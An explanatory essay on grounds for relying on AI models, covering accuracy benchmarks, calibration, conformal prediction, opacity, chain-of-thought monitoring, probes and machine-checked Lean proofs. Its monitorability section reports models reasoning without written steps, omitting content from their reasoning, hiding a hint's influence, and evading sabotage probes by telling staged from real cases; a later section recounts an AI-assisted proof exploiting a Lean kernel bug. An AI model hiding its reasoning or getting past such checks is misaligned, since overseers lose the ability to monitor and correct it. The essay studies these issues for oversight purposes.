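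Models have since become better at recalling facts, and some now abstain much more reliably. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a set of factual questions on which a wrong answer cancels out a right one and abstaining does not change the score. All but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. On a harder version from October 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and abstained or was partly right on the other 9%.

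When Claude Fable 5.2 did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining. Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 4% of such cases. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, someone who relied on all of Claude Fable 5.2's answers to these questions would be worse off than with no answers, since 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones give 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. The model might abstain more if it were told the stakes, but this test doesn't measure that.

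### Calibration

To set their own threshold, users need a probability for each answer. A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the frequency with which the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers that it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Here is an invented record of 1,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
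| 80% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% |

This tool is calibrated at 60% and 80% but overconfident at 95%. A user who acts only on answers with at least 90% confidence would expect 25 errors among those 500 answers but get 100 errors.

The tool is right 76% of the time overall, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it attached "76%" to every answer, but this would not help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability of being right. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time will average 0.1875.

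ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score to test 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all of its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident on questions about spatial reasoning and the exact wording of books.

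On the unknowable questions, the best models erred in the safer direction: they stated about 25% confidence, as if guessing blindly, but were right more often than that. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, although Flash-Lite was among Google's newest models in the test.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that the two abilities diverge, because its score equals Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The five models that did worse than calibrated guessing, some of them reasonably accurate, are better evidence. One volunteer also says little about people in general, and newer models may do better.

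Training can damage calibration too. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites later work with similar findings. Developers therefore need to measure calibration again after each stage of training.

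### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a guarantee even if the confidence is badly calibrated. The model has to give a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the user chooses how often the set may miss the right answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version. Suppose a model classifies photographs of skin as melanoma, harmless mole or wart, and the user accepts a 10% error rate:

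1. Collect 99 photographs with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Put the 99 scores in order from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new photograph, list every diagnosis that would have a score of 0.7 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%.

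If the model gives 55% to melanoma, 40% to a harmless mole and 5% to a wart, the set of plausible diagnoses contains melanoma and a harmless mole. If it gives 95% to a harmless mole, the set contains only the harmless mole.

The right diagnosis will be in the set at least 90% of the time, provided that the old and new cases are exchangeable. This means that every order in which the 100 cases could have arrived is equally probable, as it is when they are independent draws from one distribution. The new photograph also has a score for its correct diagnosis, though nobody knows it yet. Because the cases are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, counting from the lowest (ignoring ties, which can only help). The set misses the correct diagnosis only if the new score is higher than the 90th of the old ones. At least 90 old scores are then below it, so it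 ranks from 91st to 100th, which has a 10 in 100 chance of happening.

The 90 in step 3 is the total number of old and new cases, 100, multiplied by the desired 90%. For other numbers of cases, the user does the same multiplication and rounds any fraction up to the next whole number.

By this proof, even a useless model would meet the target, but its sets would be too large to help anyone. A good model gives small sets for easy cases and larger ones for hard cases, so a larger set indicates more uncertainty.

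The guarantee is an average in two ways. First, it is an average over the possible sets of 99 photographs. With one particular set, the long-run success rate will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points. Second, it is an average over patients. If nine in ten patients have light skin, and the sets of diagnoses contain the right one for 95% of them but for only 45% of the other patients, the overall rate will still be 90%.

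A hospital can fix this for known groups by calibrating separately for each. Each group then needs at least nine calibration cases for a 90% target, and far more for a stable result. But *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data's distribution.

A doctor might act only when the set contains a single diagnosis, which also creates a subgroup. Suppose 60 of 100 sets contain one diagnosis, and all ten errors fall among them. The doctor would then be wrong in one out of six of the cases acted on, even though 90% of all the sets contain the correct diagnosis.

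The proof also fails if the new cases come from a different distribution. If the hospital buys a new camera after collecting its 99 photographs, the order of the cases is no longer arbitrary, because the unfamiliar pictures all come last. Angelopoulos and Bates describe versions of the method that adjust for some kinds of change, but the user needs to know or estimate how the cases have changed.

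### Refusing when the cases have changed

The hospital will usually have plenty of photographs from the new camera before it has diagnoses for them. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, show how a learner can use them. It receives labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled ones from the new setting, and it either returns a rule or refuses. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

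- If it returns a rule, the rule's error rate in the new setting is at most ε, a limit that the user chooses.
- If the inputs in the new setting have the same distribution as the old ones, it does not refuse.

Without the second condition, a learner could satisfy the first by always refusing.

In one method, the learner checks whether each feature has about the same average in the old and new examples, then does the same for products of two features, three features and so on, up to some limit. If any of these averages differ too much, it makes no predictions. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the old examples. This works for rules that low-degree polynomials approximate closely enough. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on averages the learner has checked. Two polynomials that nearly agree on the old examples will therefore nearly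 agree on the new ones.

In the cats and dogs example, a yellow top-left pixel in the new photos would change one of these averages and could lead the learner to refuse.

Klivans and colleagues prove their results for fairly simple rules, such as straight-line boundaries and decision trees, and for training inputs with a convenient distribution, such as the bell-shaped normal distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to some neural networks. For other classes of rules, the running time of any such learner grows exponentially with the number of features. These results are still far from providing a certificate for a large language model.

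Another limit applies to every algorithm. Suppose a user subscribes to a lottery newsletter. Messages containing "lottery" may look the same as before, but many are now genuine. Because the inputs have not changed, the learner will not refuse to answer, even though the right answers are now different. Let λ be the lowest sum of error rates in the old and new settings that any single rule in the class can achieve. If no rule suits both settings, λ is large, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner's guarantee can avoid an error that grows in proportion to it. Estimating λ generally requires labels from the new setting.

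*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, November 2026) improves the part of the guarantee that a learner can control by adapting multiaccuracy, an idea from fairness research. For every rule f in the class, the learned rule must disagree with f on the new inputs no more often than f was wrong on the old examples, plus a small margin. A learner can check this without new labels.

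To see why this helps, let f be the rule whose two error rates add up to λ. Whenever the learned rule is wrong on a new case, either it disagrees with f or f is wrong too. The rate of disagreement is at most f's error rate in the old setting plus the margin. Adding f's error rate in the new setting shows that the learned rule's error rate there is at most λ plus the margin.

Suppose nothing has changed and the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, so that λ is 10%. Ignoring the margin in both cases, the earlier guarantee allowed the learned rule an error rate of 15%, because it added the best rule's training error once more, while the new one allows 10%. The new guarantee is tighter, but it still includes λ, and the user still needs to find out whether the right answers have changed.

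### Acting on a single answer

Stated confidence can already help users decide which answers to check. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and colleagues) found that Claude Opus 4.6's more confident answers were right more often. A user with time to check one answer in five should therefore start with the least confident ones, even if the stated percentages are somewhat off.

Before anyone acts on an unchecked answer because the model is 99.9% confident, they need strong evidence that such answers are right that often. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3,000 answers with that stated confidence, all of them right, to be 95% sure that the error rate is no more than 0.1%.

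*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model with a good calibration score can still produce many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it outputs. A developer can prevent some of these errors by having the system abstain or pass the question to a person when its confidence falls below a chosen threshold.

High-stakes design choices rarely provide enough cases for calibration. With 20 past releases, conformal prediction can guarantee coverage of at most 20/21, or about 95%, unless its prediction set always includes both "release" and "do not release".

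## Must people understand how a model works before relying on it?

Test results and calibrated confidence can give people reason to rely on a model even if nobody knows how it reaches its answers. Many people find this unsatisfying, especially when the model helps a doctor diagnose cancer or a judge decide on a sentence. They think unless we know what a model responds to, we can only hope its past success will continue.

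### What opacity is

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of opacity while writing about computer simulations. Under his 2009 definition, quoted in Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". These are roughly the parts that matter for judging whether the result is right.

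By this definition, a system can be opaque to some people and not to others. A bank that refuses someone a credit card may know why and choose not to explain. Müller calls this shallow opacity, and the bank could end it by giving its reasons. But if a neural network made the decision, the bank's own experts may not know the reasons either.

Humphreys also had a stronger notion, essential opacity, which Ratti (2026) discusses in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A process is essentially opaque when people, given their nature, cannot know all its relevant elements. Large networks seem to be opaque in this way, partly because they have so many numbers and partly because they construct their own features. Psychiatrists who analyse brain scans with older methods choose meaningful measurements, such as the thickness of the cortex, whereas the features a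 network constructs from the raw scan may not match any concept that psychiatrists have. Ratti replies to Humphreys that scientists can still control other important parts of the process, so opacity inside the network does not put the whole investigation beyond their control.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) explains Kathleen Creel's distinction between three things that people might want to see: how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and what happened on a particular run. Suppose a simple spam filter junks a genuine message. Someone who understands the algorithm knows that the filter adds up a number for each word and compares the total with a threshold. Someone who reads the code might notice that it treats "Lottery" and "lottery" as different words. Someone with a record of the run might find that the server had loaded last year's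 numbers by mistake.

Engineers can have all the code for a large network and a complete record of the run and still not know what rule the network learned. Publishing the code therefore does little to make the model understandable, though it may expose ordinary programming mistakes.

### The case for looking inside

The usual argument for transparency goes like this:

1. A good record shows how often a model has been right, but not which features of the cases it used.
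2. A model that uses the wrong features will fail when conditions change.
3. The only way to find out which features a model uses is to look inside it.
4. So nobody should rely on a model in changing conditions without looking inside it.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a model that detects Covid in chest X-rays. Its makers took images of Covid patients from one public collection and images of other patients from another. The model did extremely well in testing, partly because the two collections differed in how much space they showed above the patients' shoulders. A hospital could not have learned this from the test score alone.

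An ordinary test score does not show which features a model uses, but experiments can. One team cropped surgical ink out of photographs of moles and discovered, without examining any of the network's internal numbers, that it was using the ink. A model with the wrong features will not necessarily fail whenever conditions change. The Covid model might work on a new variant of the virus but fail in a hospital that positions its patients differently.

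The argument is still right that people can only test for the features they think of. Somebody had to suspect the ink before cropping it out. Looking inside the model may reveal a feature that nobody suspected, and a test can then confirm that the model uses it. In the Covid case, DeGrave and others used explanation software to find which parts of the images influenced the model. They then made new images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the model did worse on these.

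Vandenburgh argues that people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, which requires more than accuracy. Someone who reads 8:14 on a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief and a good reason for it, but does not know the time. Similarly, if one company runs 80% of a city's buses, a court cannot know from this that one of the company's buses caused a particular crash. In both cases the belief could easily have been false. Philosophers call a belief safe if it would also be true in all similar situations in which the person would hold it, and Vandenburgh argues that being in a position to know requires safety.

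On this view, the same model can be trustworthy in one hospital and not in another. For example, a Covid detector's inability to distinguish Covid from SARS does not matter where there is no SARS. But in a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct diagnosis of Covid is unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and the detector would have given the same answer.

This describes well what worries people about the shoulder example, but the standard seems too high for deciding whether to act. A doctor who suspects meningitis may rightly start antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive, without knowing that the patient has it. As with the spam filter, whether to act depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. Safety is also hard to measure. Vandenburgh points out that if the same patient stands a few centimetres to one side, the situation is very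 similar, but the X-ray may be a very different grid of pixels.

Nor does safety always require a model to use only relevant features. In one of Vandenburgh's examples, x and y are each 0 or 1, and a model has to say which value x has. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. If x is 0, z is 0. If x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. So the model is always right, although its calculation uses y, which has nothing to do with the answer. Finding an irrelevant feature inside a model is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof that the model will fail.

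### Using only models that people can understand

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a stronger demand. As Doboszewski and Elder describe her position, people who make high-stakes decisions should, at least in many contexts, use interpretable models, which are understandable from the start, instead of adding an explanation to an opaque model afterwards. Such an explanation is often a second, simpler model that approximates the outputs of the first. Rudin objects that it shows one way the opaque model might work, not how it does work.

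One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its owner keeps the formula secret. Journalists at ProPublica built their own model that reproduced its scores, and concluded that the program was biased against black people. Rudin replied that bias in the journalists' model does not prove bias in COMPAS, because a different formula could give the same scores. This is another case of underspecification, like different models fitting the same training data. The documentation suggests that COMPAS is simple enough to understand, so publishing the formula would do more to settle the question than building more imitations of it.

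Rudin argues that interpretable models can generally be as accurate as opaque ones if specialists put in the extra work. Physicists are divided. A 2018 review of deep learning at the Large Hadron Collider predicted a trade-off between performance and interpretability, but a 2022 study of star clusters found that interpretable methods produced catalogues similar in quality to existing ones.

Her demand is reasonable where a short formula does nearly as well as a network, which may be true of predictions from a defendant's age and criminal record. Nobody has a short formula for writing software or answering questions in ordinary language, so meeting her demand there means doing without a learned model. Makers can also guarantee a single property of a model without understanding the rest. Clinicians did this for prostate cancer by requiring that a more advanced tumour never raise a patient's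 predicted chance of survival.

### Relying on what works

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies reliabilism to computers and calls the view computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, even if no one can explain how. An algorithm counts as reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time.

People still need some way to tell which algorithms are reliable. Durán proposes indicators that do not depend on seeing inside the algorithm. Some are technical, such as validation against data from real patients or a history of success with the same method. Others concern how the algorithm connects with established science, including whether people who know the subject helped to design it. Durán also counts replication, debate and acceptance by other researchers. No indicator is decisive, and their importance varies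 from case to case.

His example of an unreliable algorithm had impressive test results. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network's AUC was 0.954, close to the maximum of 1. To check for overfitting, they retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%.

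Durán argues that these results give no reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects these with the distance between someone's eyes. He seems right, but his conclusion does not follow easily from his definition. If the network were right about 95% of new people, most of its outputs would be true, whether or not criminologists accepted them. Durán also doubts that the result would hold for a larger and more varied set of photographs. This objection is more convincing, because a theory of why a method works is evidence about where else it will work, and there is no such theory for this network.

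The history of medicine supports the reliabilist view that a good track record can justify relying on something without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and scientists still do not fully understand how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Trials and long experience justify these treatments. Old evidence about aspirin remains useful because the drug stays the same and human bodies change slowly. But a developer may replace a learned model after a few months, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. People who rely on a model without understanding it therefore need to retest it much more often than doctors need to repeat trials of aspirin.

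Grote and colleagues raise a difficulty for computational reliabilism. Experts' acceptance of a model is good evidence that it is reliable only if they already have sound standards for using such tools, and learned models often disrupt the standards of the fields that adopt them. For instance, people still dispute how much judges should rely on risk scores. If judges cannot agree on how to use a score well, the fact that many of them use it is weak evidence that it is reliable. The theory may therefore depend on the kind of well-ordered practice it is supposed to help establish.

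Durán discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' judgement. Durán takes this as a sign that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and not in another. But the mismatch shows only that the program and the doctors disagreed, not which of them was right.

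The objection is weaker where the right answer eventually becomes known. For example, a laboratory either finds bacteria in a blood sample or doesn't, whatever doctors think of the tool that predicted the result. In such cases the tool's record is good evidence of how reliable it is, even if the profession has not yet decided how to use the tool.

### What explanations can show

Explanation software is meant to help people understand models that are too complex to read. To explain a prediction, a well-known method called LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex one on similar cases. If a network predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted in favour of flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

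Explanation methods have exposed real faults in models. Grote and colleagues mention a network that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was using the snow in the background. They also report that the leading methods can be plainly wrong, can disagree with one another, and can be deliberately manipulated. Someone who uses an explanation as evidence that a model is reliable therefore also needs evidence that the explanation method is reliable.

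Even a perfect explanation has a limit, according to Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Scientists often explain a model in order to learn about the thing it predicts. If the model predicts well and the explanation describes the model correctly, it is tempting to conclude that the explanation also describes the world. Oh and Jin argue that this does not follow:

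1. To check that a model is reliable, scientists compare its predictions with what happens.
2. To check that an explanation is faithful, they compare it with the model.
3. Neither check examines how the world produces the outcomes.
4. So a model could pass the first check perfectly, and its explanation the second, while the model worked in a quite different way from the world.

Vandenburgh's formula shows how this can happen. The model always gives the right value of x, and a faithful explanation would show that its calculation uses y. Anyone who took this as a description of the world would wrongly conclude that y affects the outcome. A more detailed explanation would not help, because it would only describe the same calculation more precisely. Oh and Jin apply this point both to lists of important features and to detailed maps of a network's internal mechanisms.

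A network that predicts well across widely varied conditions may well have found something real, so the argument does not show that explanations are usually misleading about the world. But to show that it has, scientists need outside evidence, such as an experiment on the phenomenon itself or a theory they have already tested. Without such evidence, Oh and Jin do not even count the explanation as a serious hypothesis, because scientists cannot tell real causes from accidents of the training data.

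They agree with reliabilists that none of this is necessary for prediction. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks partly from grey hair. An insurer who wants only to predict claims can use the model if it is accurate. A doctor who wants to prevent heart attacks needs to know what causes them, and even a faithful explanation of the model would not show whether changing a patient's hair colour would reduce the risk.

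### Imaging black holes

Doboszewski and Elder examine these questions in black hole imaging, where nobody can go and look at the object to check the image. The Event Horizon Telescope makes these images by combining radio telescopes around the world. The telescopes capture only a small part of the signal, so many very different images fit the data. Software has to fill the gaps using assumptions, for example that the image is fairly smooth.

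The astronomers who imaged the black hole M87* guard against bad assumptions by making images with several methods and trusting what the methods agree on. In the 2019 image, they trust the ring but not the exact positions of the bright spots on it, which vary with the method.

This work is slow. The team published an image from its 2018 data only in 2024, and one from its 2021 data in 2025. Learned models could speed it up, and Doboszewski and Elder ask whether opacity is a reason not to use them. They propose four conditions:

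- The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers should keep track of biases that their design choices may introduce.
- They should first test the method in an area that other methods have already explored.
- If they go beyond that area, the results should agree with those of independent methods.

A network that meets the first three conditions could monitor black holes that astronomers have already imaged, at a similar level of detail. The fourth is necessary for sharper images or new kinds of target. Doboszewski and Elder see little need for the network to be interpretable in either case.

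Cosmology researchers trained a model on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. It could estimate the density of matter in a universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10%. But a model trained on one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and the researchers could not easily tell why because they did not know what the model had learned.

PRIMO, the learning method that worries Doboszewski and Elder most, is less opaque than a deep network and does not use one in its current form. It learned how coarse and fine details go together from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, and it uses these patterns to add detail that the telescopes could not capture. It has produced an image of M87* that is about twice as sharp as the original.

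Physicists wrote the simulations by hand, but nobody fully understands their failures. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the team listed eleven observed facts that a good simulation should reproduce. No simulation reproduced all of them, although six seemed to until the team ran them for longer and each failed at least one test. The team could not determine whether the physics was incomplete, one of the measurements was wrong, or the numerical methods were at fault. Any method that learns from these simulations may reproduce their mistakes.

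There is less reason to worry about M87*, because a clear group of simulations does match the observations of it. PRIMO could also reconstruct images of black holes after learning from patterns of random noise instead of simulations, though less efficiently. But its makers based their choice of the black hole's mass partly on the 2019 results, which came from the same observations, so if the new image agrees with the old one, that is not fully independent support. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers should not rely on the extra detail.

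So people can have better reason to rely on an opaque network than on a readable algorithm if they have better ways to check the network. This is strong evidence against the idea that reliance always requires understanding. It is less clear how far this applies outside astronomy. Astronomers can compare results with those from other imaging methods, and a mistake about a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone. Doboszewski and Elder see good reasons to prefer interpretable models in criminal justice, where defendants may have a right to know the reasons for their sentences.

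### Reasoning that models write down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reading it seems to be a much easier way to see how they work. A model that cannot solve a hard problem without intermediate steps has to write them where people can read them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

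Monitorability is the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning helps people monitor a model most if the model needs to write down the important steps and does not adapt the text to its readers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the Institute had expected.

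Models can now do more without writing anything down. The Institute gave models mathematics problems and measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning would have nothing to read in these cases.

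Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this ability as low in the leading models of the time. The Institute found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out particular content when told to, but still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

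In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a team at OpenAI studied what makes models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining could also solve harder problems without written reasoning, and some changes to network design had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. The team expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. If so, the problem is largely a side effect of ordinary progress, and developers cannot prevent it just by avoiding one bad training method.

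Architecture may already be making models' reasoning harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by draganover (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a network passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes each word.

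The OpenAI team calls its two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, and other work supports this caution. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the link between a model's control over its reasoning text and the difficulty of monitoring it varied with the kind of control and the test. A model that can control its reasoning may also rarely do so.

On the other hand, written reasoning can be necessary for a model to reach its answer and still leave out what people need to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from the reason it gave a particular answer. Suppose a user hints at the answer to a difficult sum. The model might write out every step of a valid calculation without mentioning that the hint made it favour that answer. A reader could use those steps to check the arithmetic,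 but not to tell whether the model is merely agreeing with its users.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries more information about its output. This made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models where earlier training had made it harder. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without that problem. The results are encouraging, but they do not show that the method would work on the most capable models or prevent them from doing more of their reasoning without writing it down.

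A model's written reasoning can still help someone decide whether to rely on its answer, because the reader may spot a mistake in it. Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence about the answer, and it becomes weaker as models depend less on the written reasoning to produce their answers.

### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a network while it runs. A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect something from these numbers, such as whether the model is reading a test question. Such measurements can detect information that a model does not write down, as Heidari and colleagues found with evaluation awareness.

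A network can contain information that it does not use. Researchers can test whether it uses the information by strengthening or weakening the internal signal and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In experiments on evaluation awareness, the behaviour changed. Such tests are better evidence about how a model works than an explanation that only reproduces its outputs, because they examine a cause inside the model.

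Inspecting a model's internals can suggest features to test and can sometimes show that one of them matters, but it cannot yet fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer. Ratti reports Humphreys' point that a network's representations are implicit and spread out, so people have to infer what they refer to. A probe can detect only what its makers thought to look for, so a negative result does not rule out other features. The AI Security Institute judges that such methods cannot yet fully replace a model's visible reasoning.

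A probe is also a learned model, so it can fail on cases that differ from its training data. To train a probe to detect sabotage, developers need examples of a model sabotaging its work, and they will usually have to stage these examples. If the model can distinguish real situations from staged ones, and its internal signals differ between the two, the probe may miss real sabotage.

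## When can an answer be checked without trusting the tool?

Explanations, probes and written reasoning give people evidence about a model, but sometimes people can ignore the model and check its answer directly. Suppose a chatbot reports that 8,633 is 89 × 97. Anyone can confirm this with a pencil, because 89 × 100 is 8,900, and subtracting 89 × 3, or 267, leaves 8,633. Finding the factors takes much more work. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order, from 2 upwards, will succeed only at the 24th attempt. The gap widens as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no published method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product within a lifetime.

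Multiplying the factors confirms the answer even if the chatbot guessed, or was wrong about every other number. The check also works for a single question unlike anything in the training data, where a record of past accuracy may not apply. Even a poor tool is useful when its answers can be checked this way. If it finds the right factors on one attempt in 50, a user who multiplies out every suggestion will need about 50 attempts on average and will never accept a wrong answer. But if the chatbot answered that 8,633 is prime, the user would have nothing to multiply and would have to repeat the search for factors or ask for a proof.

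Duede argues that a deep learning model's opacity makes no difference to what scientists may believe when they can verify its output independently, though he does not think past performance alone can justify relying on a model. The network produces an output by steps that nobody can follow, and scientists believe it because they have verified it. People treat each other's ideas the same way. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of the evidence for it. Even Koskinen, who objects to science that depends on opaque tools, accepts using them to suggest hypotheses.

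Duede argues that opacity does matter when scientists treat the output itself as a finding and could justify it only by evaluating the process that produced it. Many uses fall between these two cases, because people can check part of an answer but must rely on other evidence for the rest.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof lets people check a claim about infinitely many cases. For example, the sum of two even numbers is always even. Any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers, and their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is even.

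*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the program that mathematicians most often use for this, requires both the statement and the proof to be written in a precise language. For example, a proof that rewrites 2m + 2n as 2(m + n) has to cite the rule that allows this step. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that the rule exists and applies. The kernel rejects any proof with a step that does not follow, whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

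Formal proofs used to be too laborious for most purposes. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

Users still have to trust the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains that the proof, which Kumar produced with AI assistance, exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also got past nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written separately, because of an unrelated bug in an old version. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report.

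In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that extra checkers are worth the effort, because he knows of no case where one caught an error that a kernel had missed. He may know of none because kernels have rarely made such errors. De Moura points out that the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and that one of these bugs was already fixed in the current version of nanoda.

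Lean's developers have since added four more kernels, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so users don't have to trust Claude. They still depend on the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so there is also a version in another programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

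### What the formal statement says

No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

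Someone would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet, the theorem becomes trivial. Lean will then accept an easy proof of it, which a careless reader could mistake for a proof of the real theorem.

An expert can usually spot such errors, but may have to read a lot to do so. The same post discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra. To know what the Lean statement means, a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

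People can also misreport what a proof covers. In early October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but someone who heard only that the paper "comes with Lean" might think so. On a smaller scale, *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, examines 26 of the site's own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

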